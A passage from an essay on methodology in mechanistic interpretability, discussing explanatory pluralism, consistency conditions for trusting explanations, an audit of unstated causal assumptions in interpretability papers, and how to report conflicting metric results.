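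Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar view of neural networks. They use "ur-explanation" to mean the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this ideal, so two metrics that disagree about faithfulness can't both be fully right. But researchers can't check the metrics against the ur-explanation itself, so they still have to compare them with other evidence.

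Pluralists hold that several explanations of the same thing may be valid. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) uses a rainbow as an example. One explanation derives it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, while another follows sunlight as it enters raindrops and bends. The two are compatible, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to know.

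*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* accepts this kind of pluralism, so it compared only explanations that have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. It also considers a pragmatic position, under which an explanation only has to help researchers predict or control the network, and several explanations could therefore be acceptable. This may not satisfy someone who wants to understand how the network works, because the explanations could still describe different mechanisms.

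If two explanations predict outputs of 14 and 9 after the same swap, at least one is wrong about that swap, even under pluralism. Pluralism becomes an empty excuse if researchers can name a new purpose whenever an explanation fails a test. They can avoid this by stating the purpose before testing the explanation. For example, someone who wants to know which heads suffice can accept the circuit with head D as it stands, but someone who plans to edit D's output needs the corrected description.

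### Consistency as a condition of trust

Schuster and Boge are pluralists, but still want different methods that share an explanatory goal to agree. They propose that researchers trust an explanation only if it meets two sets of conditions.

The first set compares methods. Two methods should give the same explanation of the same model, within a tolerance that depends on the context, and different explanations of different models. If X and Y are the explanations from two methods, the first condition is

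d(X, φ(Y)) < ε,

where φ translates Y into the same form as X, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the tolerance.

The second set applies to each method separately. A method should give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge want researchers to check this before comparing methods, since several unreliable methods could agree by chance. Some methods fail this check. In one experiment they cite, most of the saliency maps tested, which highlight the important parts of an image, looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. If two such methods agreed, their agreement would be little evidence of what a network had learned.

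They regard consistency as necessary for trust but not sufficient, because consistent methods can still be wrong. Whether it is necessary depends on how good the methods are. Suppose five independent metrics each pass 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. Requiring an explanation to pass all five would reject all but 0.03% of wrong explanations, but it would also reject 41% of correct ones. Checking each metric first reduces this problem, but a metric can meet the conditions for a single method and still be biased.

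Schuster and Boge report no new experiments. They cite evidence that methods which violate their conditions are less trustworthy, but leave it to later studies to measure how often explanations that meet the conditions are correct.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Readers need to know what each test assumes to judge whether two tests could fail for the same reason. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, searched papers on mechanistic interpretability for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. A large effect can't show that this assumption holds, because a dormant circuit could also have produced it.

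Lin and Liu's audit, from May 2026, began with 10 papers that they chose to cover different methods. One person classified the papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them partially. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, three did so with caveats, and two clearly separated the score from the causal claim. Those two were mainly critiques of existing methods.

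This sample can't show how common the omission is. Even if the 10 papers had been chosen at random, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to about 26% of papers in the field having one.

Two people then classified 30 papers using only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as year and venue. They again found no dedicated section, but this is weak evidence about the papers themselves, because an abstract wouldn't normally show whether the main text has one. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a metric in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two people.

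The two people agreed about the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu see the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could also mean that the categories were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

As a check, one author also classified 20 of the same 30 papers, again from abstracts, and found similar results, with no dedicated sections and 16 papers that used a metric in place of assumptions. Because both classifications relied on the same abstracts, the second adds little independent evidence about what the full papers contain.

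Some of the classifications are also debatable. Lin and Liu state that Wang and colleagues offered no test that could have proved their IOI circuit wrong and never addressed the possibility of parallel circuits. Wang and colleagues did not list their assumptions in one place, but their completeness tests checked one of the most important ones, that there were no parallel circuits. Their circuit did badly in one of these tests.

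Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. They say their argument is based on the logic of causal claims, not on how common the problem is.

### What to report when results conflict

Lin and Liu propose that authors of papers with causal claims should:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
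- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu borrowed this practice from econometrics, where researchers routinely state what their causal claims depend on. They want AI conferences to add it to their submission checklists. Authors might fill the section with standard phrases, so Lin and Liu advise reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

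Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim about a neuron should specify what evidence would count against it, hold up when others repeat the test, and help researchers anticipate failures on new inputs. The claim about the word "doctor" would be falsifiable if its authors said beforehand that the neuron should stay inactive for men who aren't doctors.

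Neither proposal specifically requires authors to report metrics that disagree. Wimsatt comes closer by making it a step of robustness analysis to explain why agreement failed. Campbell and Fiske objected to publishing isolated correlations, because these tend to hide how strongly the method affects the scores. They recommended a table of every trait measured by every method. For circuits, this would mean publishing the scores for each property under each type of ablation, including the poor scores.

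Suppose researchers try five independent metrics and report only the passes. As in the earlier probability example, each metric passes 90% of right explanations and 20% of wrong ones, and half of the explanations are right. About 26% of wrong explanations would pass at least two of the five metrics, while 4% would pass both of two metrics chosen in advance. If readers know only that an explanation passed at least two of the five, it has a 79% chance of being right, compared with 82% if it had passed a single metric chosen in advance.

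Researchers can't run every possible test, since the six choices that Miller and colleagues list already allow hundreds of combinations. But they can report which tests they planned, which they added later, and the result of each. For the imagined IOI circuit, a useful report would include the 92% and 55% scores, the intermediate scores that connect them, and the fact that the researchers redescribed head D after the failed test.
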